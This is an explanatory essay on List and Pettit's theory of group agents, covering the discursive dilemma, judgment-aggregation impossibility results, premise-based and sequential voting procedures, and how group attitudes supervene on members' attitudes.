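# List and Pettit's Theory of Group Agents

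## What the book claims and what it takes to be an agent

*Group Agency* (2011) is a book by Christian List, a philosopher and political scientist, and Philip Pettit, a political philosopher. List and Pettit ask whether a company, a church or a state can hold beliefs, pursue goals and act in its own right, or whether such talk is only a loose way of describing many people at once. They answer that some organised groups really are agents, although such groups consist only of people with coordinated dispositions to think and act. The book has three parts. In part one, they argue that group agents are possible, even though majority voting can lead a group to contradict itself. Part two, on design, covers how to organise a group so that it gets its facts right, gives its members little reason to game its procedures, and respects their freedom. Part three, on status, covers whether group agents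 can bear responsibility, whether they are persons, and how members identify with them.

According to *Now available* (2011), a notice from the London School of Economics, where List then taught, whether such bodies are agents determines how we should explain their behaviour and whether we should hold them accountable as we do individual people. Suppose a bank misleads its customers for years. If the bank is only a collection of individuals, we have to explain what happened and assign blame by looking at each clerk, manager and director. If the bank is itself an agent, we can also ask why the bank acted as it did and whether it is to blame.

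### Between Hobbes and Gierke

List and Pettit reject two older traditions and place their own view between them. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a multitude becomes a single person when its members authorise a representative to speak and act for them. List and Pettit call this the authorization theory. It treats group agents as real, but any claim about the group can be restated as a claim about the representative and the people who authorised it. The theory also has a problem when the representative is an assembly that decides by majority, as Hobbes allowed, because an assembly of sensible people can vote for things that cannot all be true.

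The German legal historian Otto von Gierke, writing in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, took the opposite view, that a corporation was something like a living organism, with a life and a will beyond those of its members. List and Pettit call this the animation theory. It treats groups as real agents, but it depends on an extra element in them that nobody has found.

List and Pettit want to reach Gierke's conclusion without the ingredient. They call their position non-redundant realism, meaning that group agents exist and that talk of individuals cannot readily replace talk of them. List writes in *Group agency and social ontology* that good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and goals to groups, but that group agency still has "individualistic" foundations. Raimo Tuomela, a philosopher with a rival theory of groups, reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical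 Reviews and thought the tension between these two claims was its main philosophical interest. He called the individualism "very permissive", since it rules out little beyond mysterious spirits.

### The three conditions

List and Pettit do not begin with groups. They ask what any agent needs, and only then whether a group can have it. An agent, on their account, has

- representational states, which depict how things are in its environment;
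- motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be;
- a capacity to process these states and to intervene in the environment when it fails to match a motivating specification.

Beliefs and judgments are representational attitudes, and desires and preferences are motivational ones. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes the conception as functional, with the three conditions individually necessary and jointly sufficient. A functional conception identifies a state by its role, meaning its causes and effects, and leaves open what the state is made of. Neurons or circuits might fill that role, and perhaps a group's minutes and treasurer could too.

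The book's example of an agent is a small robot on a table-top with some cylinders. The robot moves around scanning them, sets upright any that are lying on their sides, and leaves them alone when all are standing. Its representational state is whatever changes inside it when a cylinder falls, without which it would never respond. Its motivational state is whatever stays fixed and marks "upright" as the position to restore. Its capacity to process and act is the machinery that leads from the mismatch between the two to the movement. It can occasionally mishandle a cylinder near the edge of the table and still be an agent. A stone that always rolls down to the same place in a valley is not an agent. If a wall is in its way, it stops there, because nothing in the stone represents the valley or aims at it.

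A housing co-operative of twelve households can meet all three conditions. Its surveyor reports that the boiler is failing, the members discuss the report and accept it, and the secretary records the judgment. The co-operative's rules commit it to keeping the building habitable and the rents low. Based on that judgment and those goals, the members vote to replace the boiler, and the treasurer pays for it. If a second survey shows that the boiler is sound, the treasurer cancels the order. The co-operative would still meet the conditions if half the households were replaced, as long as the newcomers kept to the rules. The households meet the conditions by organising, without the addition of any spirit.

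A market does not meet the conditions for agency. Its prices respond to shortages, so they could loosely be read as representations, but nothing in the market specifies how things ought to be, and nobody acts on its behalf to bring that about. Prices result from buyers wanting to pay less and sellers wanting to get more. An electorate comes closer because it delivers a verdict, but it cannot act on that verdict, which is the government's job, or check it against earlier ones. Voters can approve a tax cut and a spending rise on the same day, and no part of the electorate has the task of reconciling them. A state differs because its parliaments, courts and ministries can act on decisions and reconcile them.

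### Interpretation and rationality

To treat the robot as an agent is to take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do from what it believes, what it wants, and what it would be rational to do given both. One could predict a simple robot's behavior by tracing its wiring instead, but with a person or a large firm there is little choice but to take the intentional stance. A grocer who wonders how a supermarket chain will respond to a price cut thinks about the chain's goals and beliefs rather than interviewing its forty thousand employees.

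The intentional stance works only on systems that are more or less rational. If a system might do anything regardless of its beliefs and desires, ascribing them to it would predict nothing. List and Pettit therefore set out three kinds of standards. Attitude-to-fact standards require representations to fit the evidence, so a robot that registers standing cylinders as fallen violates them. Attitude-to-action standards require the agent to do what its attitudes call for, so a robot violates them if it registers a fallen cylinder, has the goal of righting it, and sits still. Attitude-to-attitude standards require the attitudes to fit one another, which rules out representing one cylinder as both upright and fallen, or aiming at two arrangements that cannot both exist. An agent has to meet all of these standards only within feasible limits and under fairly normal conditions.

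Groups have the most trouble with the attitude-to-attitude standards because majority voting can produce an inconsistent set of verdicts even when each member is consistent, a problem called the discursive dilemma. But groups have one advantage over the robot, which can conform to the standards but doesn't understand them. People can notice that two of their beliefs conflict and ask which to give up, and List and Pettit reserve the word "reasoning" for this. An organised group can reason too, through its members. For example, someone at a meeting may point out that the co-operative decided the opposite in March, and the members then have to deal with the conflict.

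### How a group gets started

Groups seldom meet these conditions by chance. In List and Pettit's account, the basic way to form a group agent is through a joint intention, which they analyse in terms of individual attitudes. People jointly intend something when each intends that they together promote a goal, each intends to do an allotted part in a plan for reaching it, each forms these intentions partly because they believe the others do too, and all of this is a matter of common awareness among them.

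A group does not have an intention just because its members all happen to have the same one. In *Group Agents*, a critical notice of the book, Cathal O'Madagain (2012) gives the example of Cuba's governing party, whose members might all happen to intend to have coffee with breakfast tomorrow. It does not follow that Cuba intends to have coffee. O'Madagain also relates the philosopher John Searle's example of people in a park running for shelter from the rain and a dance troupe making a coordinated exit in exactly the same way. An onlooker could not tell the two groups apart, but only the dancers have a common plan.

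The dancers are still not a group agent, because they act together only once. A group agent needs members who jointly intend to maintain a body that forms judgments and goals over time and acts on them. Some members may take an active part in this, fully aware of the group's ends. Others may only authorise the group to act for them, so List and Pettit keep Hobbes's idea as one of two roles a member can play.

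One objection to this account, which O'Madagain reports from earlier debates about collective intention, is that nobody can intend what they do not believe they can bring about, and an ordinary member cannot bring about what a whole group does. The condition about believing in the others' intentions partly answers this, because each member counts on the rest, as a person lifting one corner of a piano counts on the other three. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a deeper puzzle. Pettit holds that individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason at the collective level, but that undertaking looks like something only an agent could do, so the group agent would have to exist before it was formed. The natural reply is that the founders take the first step as individuals with a joint intention, and that acting jointly does not require a group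 agent. This reply works only if joint intentions reduce to individual ones.

Tuomela doubts that a theory built from private attitudes can fully account for group membership. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that asking "What should I do, given what I expect of the others?" can lead to a different action than asking "What should we do as a group?", even in the same situation. He also complains, with some justice, that List and Pettit barely discuss competing accounts of joint intention, although they give joint intention a large role in forming groups.

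The damage to the theory is limited, however, because joint intention is not one of the three conditions. A later article, also titled *Group Agency*, notes that most scholars think a group agent must have a corresponding group intention, while List and Pettit allow that group agents can arise without a joint intention in certain circumstances. A functionalist should allow this, because whether a group is organised to function as an agent is a separate question from how it came to be organised that way.

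### Is functional organisation enough?

List and Pettit's argument depends heavily on the claim that whatever functions as a belief is a belief. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez rejects this claim. He argues that an intentional act requires a single being that forms an intention in its own mind and carries it out with its own body. In his view, a company lacks this unity because some people do its thinking and others carry out its actions, so talk of what the company intends is at best figurative.

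Pettit replied to views of this kind in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014). He rejects the claims that ascribing agency to groups is metaphor, that the agency really belongs to some individual or set of individuals, and that social theory could do without group agents. For Pettit, something is an agent because of how it is organised to function. Velasquez is right that a company has no single brain, but on this view unity also depends on function. If the co-operative's judgments, goals and payments fit together and are used to correct one another, it has the unity that agency requires. Anyone who also requires a living mind needs to explain what that would add.

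O'Madagain objects that groups lack the feelings that desire requires. List and Pettit show that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes without being identical to them. But a shape made of dots is not a dot, and a pile of chairs is not a chair, so an aggregate of desires need not be a desire. O'Madagain argues that it is not one, because List and Pettit themselves accept that groups are not conscious, and it is hard to see how something with no feelings about an outcome could desire it. The success of the intentional stance with groups doesn't show that they have desires, since it also works on the ghosts in Pac-Man, which are configurations of pixels.

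The point about chairs is correct, but List and Pettit do not need to infer that a group's goal is a desire from the fact that desires went into it. They can say that the goal is a motivational state because of what it does. The co-operative's commitment to low rents guides its spending, and would guide it differently if the facts were different. The point about feeling goes deeper, and here the two sides mean different things by "desire". On the functional reading, the robot also has a desire, though a very thin one, and perhaps the program behind a Pac-Man ghost does too. Many people will resist that conclusion, but List and Pettit can accept it, since they treat personhood, and the responsibility and rights that make the question matter more, as requiring much more than agency.

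*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a different test for group agency, mainly out of concern that several AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent. A group counts as one agent if a simpler causal model that replaces it with a single goal-directed decision-maker correctly predicts what the group does, including after interventions on its members. In a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, treating each country as an agent reduced the prediction error by 88.6% when citizens voted by the median rule, but increased it by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen decided. List and Pettit ask whether a group has representations, motivations and a way of processing them, whereas this test is based only on behaviour and allows for degrees of agency. A market might pass it, and Jørgensen and colleagues mention markets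 among the groups that people intuitively treat as collective agents.

### Must an agent be rational?

The theory also rests on the demand that agents be rational. In *Must Group Agents Be Rational*, the economist Robert Sugden (2012) doubts that agency requires so much. People often violate decision theory, the formal account of consistent choice. For instance, they reverse their preferences when the same options are worded differently. Nobody concludes that they are not agents, so Sugden questions why a group should have to be more rational.

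Part of the answer is that List and Pettit ask for rationality only within feasible limits, and an agent can break the rules of decision theory fairly often and still be easy to interpret. The objection remains, though, because in the formal part of the book they look for procedures that yield consistent and complete group judgments whatever combination of consistent and complete views the members hold, and no human being meets a standard like that. One argument for the stricter demand is that inconsistency is more dangerous in a group. One department of a company can act on a judgment while another acts on its denial, with customers and creditors relying on both, whereas a person with inconsistent views has only one body and usually ends up doing one thing.

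The political philosopher Gerald Gaus raised a different objection, that List and Pettit's approach is constructivist, meaning that they start from principles of rationality and design procedures to satisfy them. He contrasted this with an ecological approach, inspired by Friedrich Hayek, Vernon Smith and Gerd Gigerenzer, in which a rule is rational if it works well in the setting where people use it. For example, a shop that always adds the same mark-up to its costs may do better than a rival that tries to work out the ideal price of every item, even if the mark-up rule has no deeper justification.

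List and Pettit stood by the rationality standard in their 2012 reply. They can do so because their three conditions do not specify how a group must reach its judgments. A rule of thumb that keeps a shop's prices and promises consistent satisfies the conditions as well as a calculation would. They and Gaus disagree more sharply about rules that work well in their usual setting but yield contradictions outside it. Gaus thinks such a rule may be good enough. But a group that has to honour contracts and answer to courts cannot count on staying in the usual setting, so List and Pettit have the stronger argument about such groups.

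## Why majority voting can make a group inconsistent, and how to avoid it

An organised group needs a way to turn its members' judgments into its own, and the obvious one is to take a majority vote on each question. The case for this is strong when there is a single yes-or-no question. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, start from Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority voting is the only procedure that handles every combination of votes, counts all votes equally, treats both options alike and responds in the right direction when someone changes sides. But when a group has several connected questions to settle, majority voting can give it inconsistent judgments.

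### The three-judge court

The standard example comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under legal doctrine, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
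| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent. But if the court adopts the majority view on each question, it holds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. This can happen because the majorities on contract and breach are made up of different judges. Judges 1 and 2 believe there was a contract, Judges 1 and 3 believe there was a breach, and only Judge 1 believes both.

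Kornhauser and Sager focused on a choice that courts face between two ways of voting. If the judges vote only on liability, the defendant wins, but if they vote on contract and breach and derive liability from those verdicts, the defendant loses. Kornhauser named this the doctrinal paradox. Pettit, and later List and Pettit together, identified a more general problem, the discursive dilemma, which is that the majority verdicts are themselves inconsistent. It doesn't depend on law or on calling some propositions premises. According to *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009), the dilemma can arise whenever a group has to judge three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one of them were dropped. "Valid contract", "breach" and "not liable" form such a set.

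The questions can also come up at different times. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes bear on the answer. Any group that keeps a record of its decisions and has to answer for them will eventually be in this position.

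### The impossibility theorem

To find out whether another rule would do better than majority voting, List and Pettit set up the problem abstractly. An agenda is the set of connected propositions on which a group must form judgments, together with their negations. A profile lists each member's set of judgments. An aggregation function is a rule that turns each admissible profile into one set of group judgments. Majority voting is an aggregation function, and so is a rule that always adopts the chair's judgments.

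They then ask for a function that meets four conditions:

- Universal domain: the function works for every combination of individually rational judgment sets.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are consistent and complete on the agenda.
- Anonymity: all members count equally.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for all propositions.

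According to the theorem in *Group Agency*, no aggregation function satisfies all four conditions (universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and systematicity) if the agenda contains two independent propositions and a suitable compound of them, such as "P and Q". In 2002, List and Pettit listed only universal domain, anonymity and systematicity as conditions. They proved that no function meeting these three always yields judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed, where deductive closure means accepting whatever follows from what one already accepts. This earlier version includes collective rationality in its description of the output instead of listing it as a condition.

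The proof for three members uses the judges' votes from before. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q "there was a breach". Judges 1 and 2 accept P, judges 1 and 3 accept Q, and judges 2 and 3 accept "not both P and Q", so each proposition has exactly two supporters. Systematicity means that the group's verdict on any proposition depends only on who supports it, under the same rule for all propositions. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters counts. The group must therefore accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must accept not-P, not-Q and "P and Q", because it has to take a view on everything, and this is also a contradiction.

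The proof doesn't assume majority voting, so a two-thirds rule or any other way of counting votes fails too. For a larger odd number of members, List and Pettit add people in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, so the three propositions still have equal numbers of supporters. For an even number, they arrange the profile so that "P and Q" has as many supporters as its negation, and the group has to accept both or neither.

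The result resembles Kenneth Arrow's theorem about preferences, which generalises an older voting paradox. In that paradox, one voter ranks three options x, y, z, a second ranks them y, z, x and a third z, x, y, so majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. List and Pettit point out that a ranking can be rewritten as a set of judgments such as "x is preferable to y", which makes the cycle another inconsistent set of majority judgments. They deny that either theorem follows trivially from the other.

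### What each way out costs

Since the four conditions cannot hold together, a group that wants consistent judgments has to give something up.

The group could give up universal domain and hope that its members' views are orderly enough. Unidimensional alignment, for example, is sufficient. It means that the members can be arranged from left to right so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then in the majority on every proposition, so the group's judgments match that person's and are consistent. The three judges can't be arranged this way because Judge 3 is alone on the contract, Judge 2 on the breach and Judge 1 on liability. Each would have to stand at an end of the line, but only two can. Discussion may bring a group closer to alignment, but it may not, and a court can't refuse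 to decide a case because its judges' views don't align.

List reports a theorem by Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees that if a group gives up anonymity but keeps the other three conditions, the only functions left on the same agendas are dictatorships, in which one fixed member's judgments always become the group's. This rules out giving the chair just a little extra weight. List and Pettit suggest a milder arrangement, in which someone has authority to step in only when the votes conflict, subject to appeal. They think company directors play roughly this role, with a shareholder revolt as the last resort. But this arrangement gives up systematicity as well as anonymity.

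A group can also avoid inconsistency by giving up completeness, the part of collective rationality that requires a view on everything, and accepting a proposition only if a large enough supermajority does. If k is the number of propositions up for a vote, counting a proposition and its negation as one, any threshold above (k-1)/k guarantees consistency. List refines this by defining k as the size of the largest set of propositions on the agenda that is inconsistent but would become consistent if any one of them were removed. In the court case k is 3 under both definitions, so any threshold above two thirds works. If more than two thirds of the members accept each of three propositions, fewer than one third reject each, so at least one member accepts all three. Since that member is consistent, the three propositions are consistent with each other.

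For three judges, more than two thirds means all three, and in the table they don't all agree on any proposition, so the court would have no view on the contract, the breach or the liability. A larger group may reach some views but fail to accept what follows from them. Suppose seven of ten members accept p and seven accept "if p then q", but only four accept both. The group accepts p and "if p then q", but it has no view on q, because only those four accept q and the six who reject it are also too few. List mentions the UN Security Council as a body that may be able to tolerate the risk of stalemate, but a company that has to pay its suppliers on time probably can't.

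That leaves systematicity, which List thinks is the best condition to relax, as he and Pettit also argue in the book. It has two parts, and independence is the one that must be dropped. Independence requires the group's judgment on a proposition to ignore what members think about every other proposition. This is not very plausible when propositions are connected. Whether there was a contract bears on whether the defendant is liable, so it is strange to require a court to settle liability without considering its own finding on the contract.

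A group can drop independence and still treat all propositions alike by choosing the consistent set of judgments that differs least, in total, from its members' sets. In the court case, this produces a three-way tie between the judges' own sets, because each differs from the other two by a total of four judgments. Most of the discussion has been about rules that give some propositions priority over others.

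### Premises first

Under the premise-based procedure, the group votes only on the premises and accepts whatever conclusion follows from the results. The court votes two to one that there was a valid contract and two to one that there was a breach. Together these findings imply liability, so the court holds the defendant liable without voting on that question, even though two of the three judges think the defendant is not liable.

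The procedure can overrule even a unanimous group. List and Pettit describe three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. Each premise therefore passes by two votes to one, and the company gives up the pay rise even though no employee favours doing so.

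The company has accepted all three premises, so if it turned the guard down, it could not tell an injured worker which one it denied. This is a reply to readers who take the result as a refutation of the procedure. A group that votes only on the conclusion avoids contradicting its own premises, but it then has no reasons for its decision. A court that did this would find the defendant not liable without having any view on whether there was a contract.

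The sequential priority procedure is more general. The group considers propositions in a fixed order and votes on one only if its earlier judgments don't already settle it. Suppose three government ministers consider p ("we can afford a budget deficit"), "if p then q", and q ("we should increase spending on health care"). The first minister accepts all three propositions. The second accepts p and rejects the other two. The third accepts "if p then q" and rejects the other two.

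| Order | Settled by vote | Settled by what came before |
|---|---|---|
| p, "if p then q", q | Accept p, accept "if p then q" | Accept q |
| p, q, "if p then q" | Accept p, reject q | Reject "if p then q" |
| "if p then q", q, p | Accept "if p then q", reject q | Reject p |

The ministers' opinions are the same in every row, but the majority on whichever proposition comes last is always overruled. So whoever controls the order can decide whether hospitals get the money. List notes that order dependence can also be a virtue, since some propositions ought to come first, as constitutional law comes before ordinary law.

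### Who chooses the order?

List and Pettit accept that an agenda-setter could exploit the procedure. O'Madagain thinks that trying to prevent this leads to a regress. The group needs a principle for ordering its questions, so that no one can manipulate the order case by case. It has to decide on that principle, presumably by argument, and the argument will have connected premises of its own, which the group must also take in some order. That order needs a principle too, and so on without end. The group can stop the regress by choosing an order at random or following tradition, but then its judgments depend on an order it never reasoned about.

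This doesn't show that the group will be inconsistent. Any fixed order gives consistent judgments, even one chosen at random. The group also may not have to agree on an argument for the order. It can vote on the single question of whether to use it, where majority voting is safe, and members can vote yes for different reasons. Somebody still has to propose the order, so the agenda-setter keeps some power. O'Madagain concedes that individuals lack an ultimate justification in much the same way. People do not choose the order in which they become convinced of things, and they also eventually run out of reasons.

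In practice, members may also disagree about which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit admit that premises have no independent distinguishing mark. One member may be sure of P and of Q and infer that both are true, while another is surer that they are not both true and infers that P or Q must be false. When critics took List and Pettit to favour the premise-based procedure in general, they replied in 2012 that it had never been their default. Their 2002 paper supports this, since it already mentions that a group can restore consistency by overturning the majority view on a premise instead of the majority view on the conclusion.

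More flexible procedures leave that choice open and rely on feedback. The members take a provisional vote on each question as it comes up, and someone checks the result against the group's earlier judgments. If there is a conflict, the members are told and discuss which judgment to give up, which may well be an old one. The housing co-operative dealt with its decision from March this way. This is closer to what a sensible person does than following a fixed order, but it still breaks systematicity, because the group's judgment on one proposition depends on its judgments on others. A drawback is that nobody can work out the group's judgment from the votes alone. The members also have to agree on what to revise, and no theorem guarantees that they will.

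### Which procedure gets the facts right?

Consistent judgments can still be false, so it also matters which procedure is more accurate. Suppose a university committee grants tenure to candidates who are good at both research and teaching. Each member is right about each criterion with probability 0.6, independently of the other criterion and of the other members. If a candidate meets both criteria, a given member recognises this with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

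A larger committee does worse if it votes directly on whether to grant tenure. Most members will probably misjudge the candidate on at least one criterion, and with 101 members the chance of a majority for tenure is about 0.2%. Voting on research and teaching separately makes a larger committee more reliable, because Condorcet's jury theorem then applies. According to the theorem, if members judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. A committee of 101 has about a 98% chance of getting each criterion right and about a 96% chance of getting both right.

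The advantage is less clear in small committees. A three-member committee recognises the good candidate 42% of the time if it votes on the premises, against 30% if it votes on the conclusion. But it also wrongly promotes a candidate who meets only one criterion 23% of the time, against 15%. And if members judge each criterion correctly more than about 71% of the time, each of them is more likely than not to recognise the good candidate, so a large committee will do so under either procedure.

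The jury theorem also implies that majority voting makes error more likely when a group's members are more often wrong than right, as most people would be about a hard question in physics. For such cases List and Pettit propose a distributed premise-based procedure, in which a subgroup of experts settles each premise and the whole group accepts what follows. This relaxes anonymity too, because members no longer count equally on every question. O'Madagain objects that the group first has to identify its experts, and that people without expertise are bad at recognising it, even when they pool their judgments. This problem is serious if members have only their own impressions to go on, but less so if they can check a track record, since people can count how often a forecaster was right without understanding meteorology.

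### Judgments that are not yes-or-no

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that the same dilemma arises when groups estimate quantities. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the two. Each expert's figures multiply correctly. The panel takes the median, or middle, estimate for each quantity and gets 106 thousand euros per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion euros. But 106 thousand times 26 million is 2,756 billion. Averaging the estimates also produces a mismatch.

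Dietrich and List prove that no better formula is waiting to be found. Their theorem covers any problem with a constraint that links three or more variables and does not reduce to constraints between pairs. For such problems no rule can accept every profile of consistent estimates, always return consistent ones, and also meet four further conditions:

- It counts members equally.
- When the members split into two camps, it does not favour one camp's estimates because of what they are.
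- It settles each variable by looking only at the estimates of that variable.
- It keeps the group's answer unchanged when another member comes round to it.

Averaging fails the last of these. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15. If someone who said 10 then switches to 15, the average goes up.

The median does better on accuracy than on consistency. Dietrich and List prove a result for it that resembles the jury theorem. Suppose members judge independently and are equally competent, and each has a better than even chance of not guessing too high and a better than even chance of not guessing too low. Then the probability that the median is exactly right approaches 1 as the group grows. Inconsistencies also become less likely, since the true values are consistent with one another. But real experts read the same reports, and the same bad evidence can mislead them all.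 If they are merely competent more often than not, larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability levels off short of certainty.

For a panel of ordinary size, Dietrich and List suggest going back to premises. The panel takes the median for output per worker and for the number of workers, and multiplies them to get a GDP of 2,756 billion. The choice of premises matters here as it did for the ministers. Had the panel started from output per worker and GDP, it would have derived about 27.4 million workers instead of 26 million. GDP seems the natural quantity to derive in this example, but in a climate model, where the variables all affect one another, there may be no natural choice of premises.

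## How the group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes

List and Pettit hold that a group has views of its own, not just a summary of its members' views, even when a voting procedure derives the group's judgments from theirs. They also hold that a group's views cannot change unless something about its members changes. They reconcile these claims using the concept of supervenience, which philosophers also apply to the relation between minds and brains.

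The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* defines A-properties as supervening on B-properties if two things cannot differ in their A-properties without also differing in their B-properties. Suppose a forger copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* so exactly that every molecule of pigment is in the same place. The copy must look the same as the original, because a painting cannot look different unless its pigment differs. The look of a painting therefore supervenes on its pigment. The identity of the painter does not, because the forgery has the same pigment but a different painter.

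A group's attitudes could supervene on its members' attitudes in two ways. Under proposition-wise supervenience, the members' attitudes on a proposition fix the group's attitude on that same proposition. To know whether a court thinks there was a breach of contract, one would only need to know what each judge thinks about the breach. Under holistic supervenience, the members' whole sets of attitudes fix the group's set, so one might also need to know what the judges think about everything else on the agenda. List and Pettit had already argued in a 2006 article, *Group Agency and Supervenience*, that a rational group generally needs the holistic form, which they called "setwise" at the time.

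Both claims take the group's procedure as given. List and Pettit accept that the same individual attitudes can lead two groups to different judgments if the groups use different procedures. The procedure adds nothing beyond the members, since a group has one only because people are disposed to follow it.

### Why proposition-wise supervenience fails

List and Pettit require what they call robust group rationality. The group's attitudes must depend on its members' attitudes in a way that makes the group's views consistent and complete whenever each member's views are. A group that is coherent only when its members happen to agree does not meet this requirement, because its coherence is a matter of luck.

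This requirement combines two conditions of the impossibility theorem, universal domain and collective rationality. Proposition-wise supervenience adds independence, one of the two parts of systematicity. If the group's attitude also depends on its members' attitudes in the same way for every proposition, systematicity holds in full. No procedure that counts members equally can then satisfy all the conditions, and if equality is dropped, only dictatorships satisfy the rest.

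The impossibility can be avoided if the dependence can vary between propositions. A court could affirm the contract, the breach or the liability only when all three judges do, and deny it otherwise. Its verdicts would never conflict, because all the judges accept "P and Q" exactly when all of them accept P and all of them accept Q. But the rule is heavily biased towards "no", and its verdicts can be inconsistent if the agenda includes "P or Q". If all the judges accept that proposition, some because they accept only P and others because they accept only Q, the court will affirm "P or Q" while denying both P and Q. Later theorems show that, for agendas this rich, the only proposition-wise rules that are robustly rational and respect unanimous opinion are dictatorships.

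Holistic supervenience avoids the impossibility result because it lets the court's view on liability depend on the votes on contract and breach. The proof of the theorem used a case in which three propositions had equal support, so the group had to treat them alike. If the group's view on a proposition can also depend on members' views on other propositions, the group can reach different verdicts on equally supported propositions. The premise-based procedure, its distributed version and the sequential priority procedure all achieve robust rationality in this way.

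### A decision that every member opposes

The example of the three workers choosing between a pay rise and a guard against electrocution shows how far the group's view can differ from its members' views.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
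| Company, voting on premises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Now suppose that all three workers thought the danger was slight, the guard effective and the loss bearable. They would all still oppose the sacrifice, but this time the company would too. The workers' attitudes to the sacrifice are the same in both cases but the company's differs, so proposition-wise supervenience fails. Holistic supervenience still holds, because the workers' attitudes to the premises also differ between the cases.

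Such gaps can arise in many ways. Each worker can answer the three premise questions in eight ways, which makes 512 possible profiles. The company makes the sacrifice in 64 of them. At least two workers oppose it in 42 of those 64, and all three oppose it in 6. These figures count possible profiles and don't measure how often real workers would disagree in these ways.

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) used this case to argue that some groups "collectivize reason", meaning that they keep the group's judgments consistent even if they must endorse a conclusion that all their members reject. He called such groups psychologically autonomous but denied that they have any collective consciousness or *Geist* (spirit of the whole).

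### What kind of autonomy is this?

*Can Groups Be Agents?* (Kang 2015), a thesis on List and Pettit's theory, explains that their book distinguishes two grades of autonomy. A group has weak autonomy if its members' attitudes on a proposition are not sufficient to determine the group's attitude on it. It has strong autonomy if those attitudes are not necessary either. The company has both grades of autonomy on the pay sacrifice, because three noes in the last column don't settle its decision, and the workers could leave that column blank without affecting the result.

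For List and Pettit, another source of autonomy is multiple realizability, meaning that many different arrangements of members' attitudes can produce the same group attitude. The company's decision to buy the guard could rest on any of 64 profiles. Describing the actual profile explains how the decision came about this time, but not what that profile has in common with the other 63. When a company has thousands of employees and informal procedures, an outsider usually cannot find out the profile and has to think about the company's own beliefs and goals, as the grocer does when facing the supermarket chain.

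List and Pettit describe this autonomy as epistemological rather than ontological, meaning that it concerns what people can know and explain and adds nothing to the world. Someone who knew the rule and all nine votes on the premises could work out the company's decision with certainty. This is why their non-redundant realism is only the view that individual-level talk cannot *readily* replace talk of groups.

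Tuomela points out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that members, or at least some individuals, still choose the group's decision procedure. That is true, but choosing a procedure is different from choosing its results. The three workers might adopt premise voting without foreseeing that it would cost them a pay rise. However, if they repealed the procedure whenever they disliked an outcome, the company would have very little autonomy.

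### Why List and Pettit still call themselves individualists

List and Pettit's individualism rules out only extra ingredients such as Gierke's. It is weaker than methodological individualism, which Tuomela defines as the doctrine that explanations of the social world must be essentially in terms of individuals and their properties. That doctrine seems to rule out explanations such as "the company bought the guard because it judged the danger serious." Supervenience makes the weaker view precise, because it means that the members' attitudes and their way of combining them fully determine the group's attitudes. An individualist of this kind can explain a purchase by citing the company's judgment, just as someone who thinks that minds depend on brains can explain a purchase by citing the buyer's beliefs.

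But supervenience means only that two things vary together. Tuomela complains that List and Pettit do not discuss its ground, including whether the dependence is conceptual, epistemic or ontological, for instance causal. The complaint is fair, although their theory can supply an answer. In a company with written rules, two votes out of three count as the company's judgment because the members have agreed that they will, much as crossing a line counts as scoring a goal. In a firm whose judgments emerge from months of memos and meetings, the connection looks more causal. A functionalist can accept both kinds of dependence. So the way a group is organised explains why its attitudes depend on its members' attitudes, and supervenience is a constraint that the explanation has to meet.

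Tuomela disputes the constraint itself. He distinguishes attitudes people hold as private persons, in the "I-mode", from those they hold as members of a group, in the "we-mode". A tenant may privately want a more attractive building and still, as a member of a housing co-operative, stand by its commitment to low rents. We-mode attitudes presuppose the group, so List and Pettit could not use them to explain the group's attitudes without circularity. On Tuomela's view, a group's attitudes need not supervene on its members' I-mode attitudes.

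Others doubt that an unmysterious account needs supervenience. *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality*, a commentary on List and Pettit's 2006 article, proposes that systematic feedback between a group's rationality and some of its members' dispositions is probably enough. The philosopher Brian Hedden separates the two levels further by proposing to assess a group's rationality without reference to its members' attitudes.

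### Is a group's belief just its members' acceptance?

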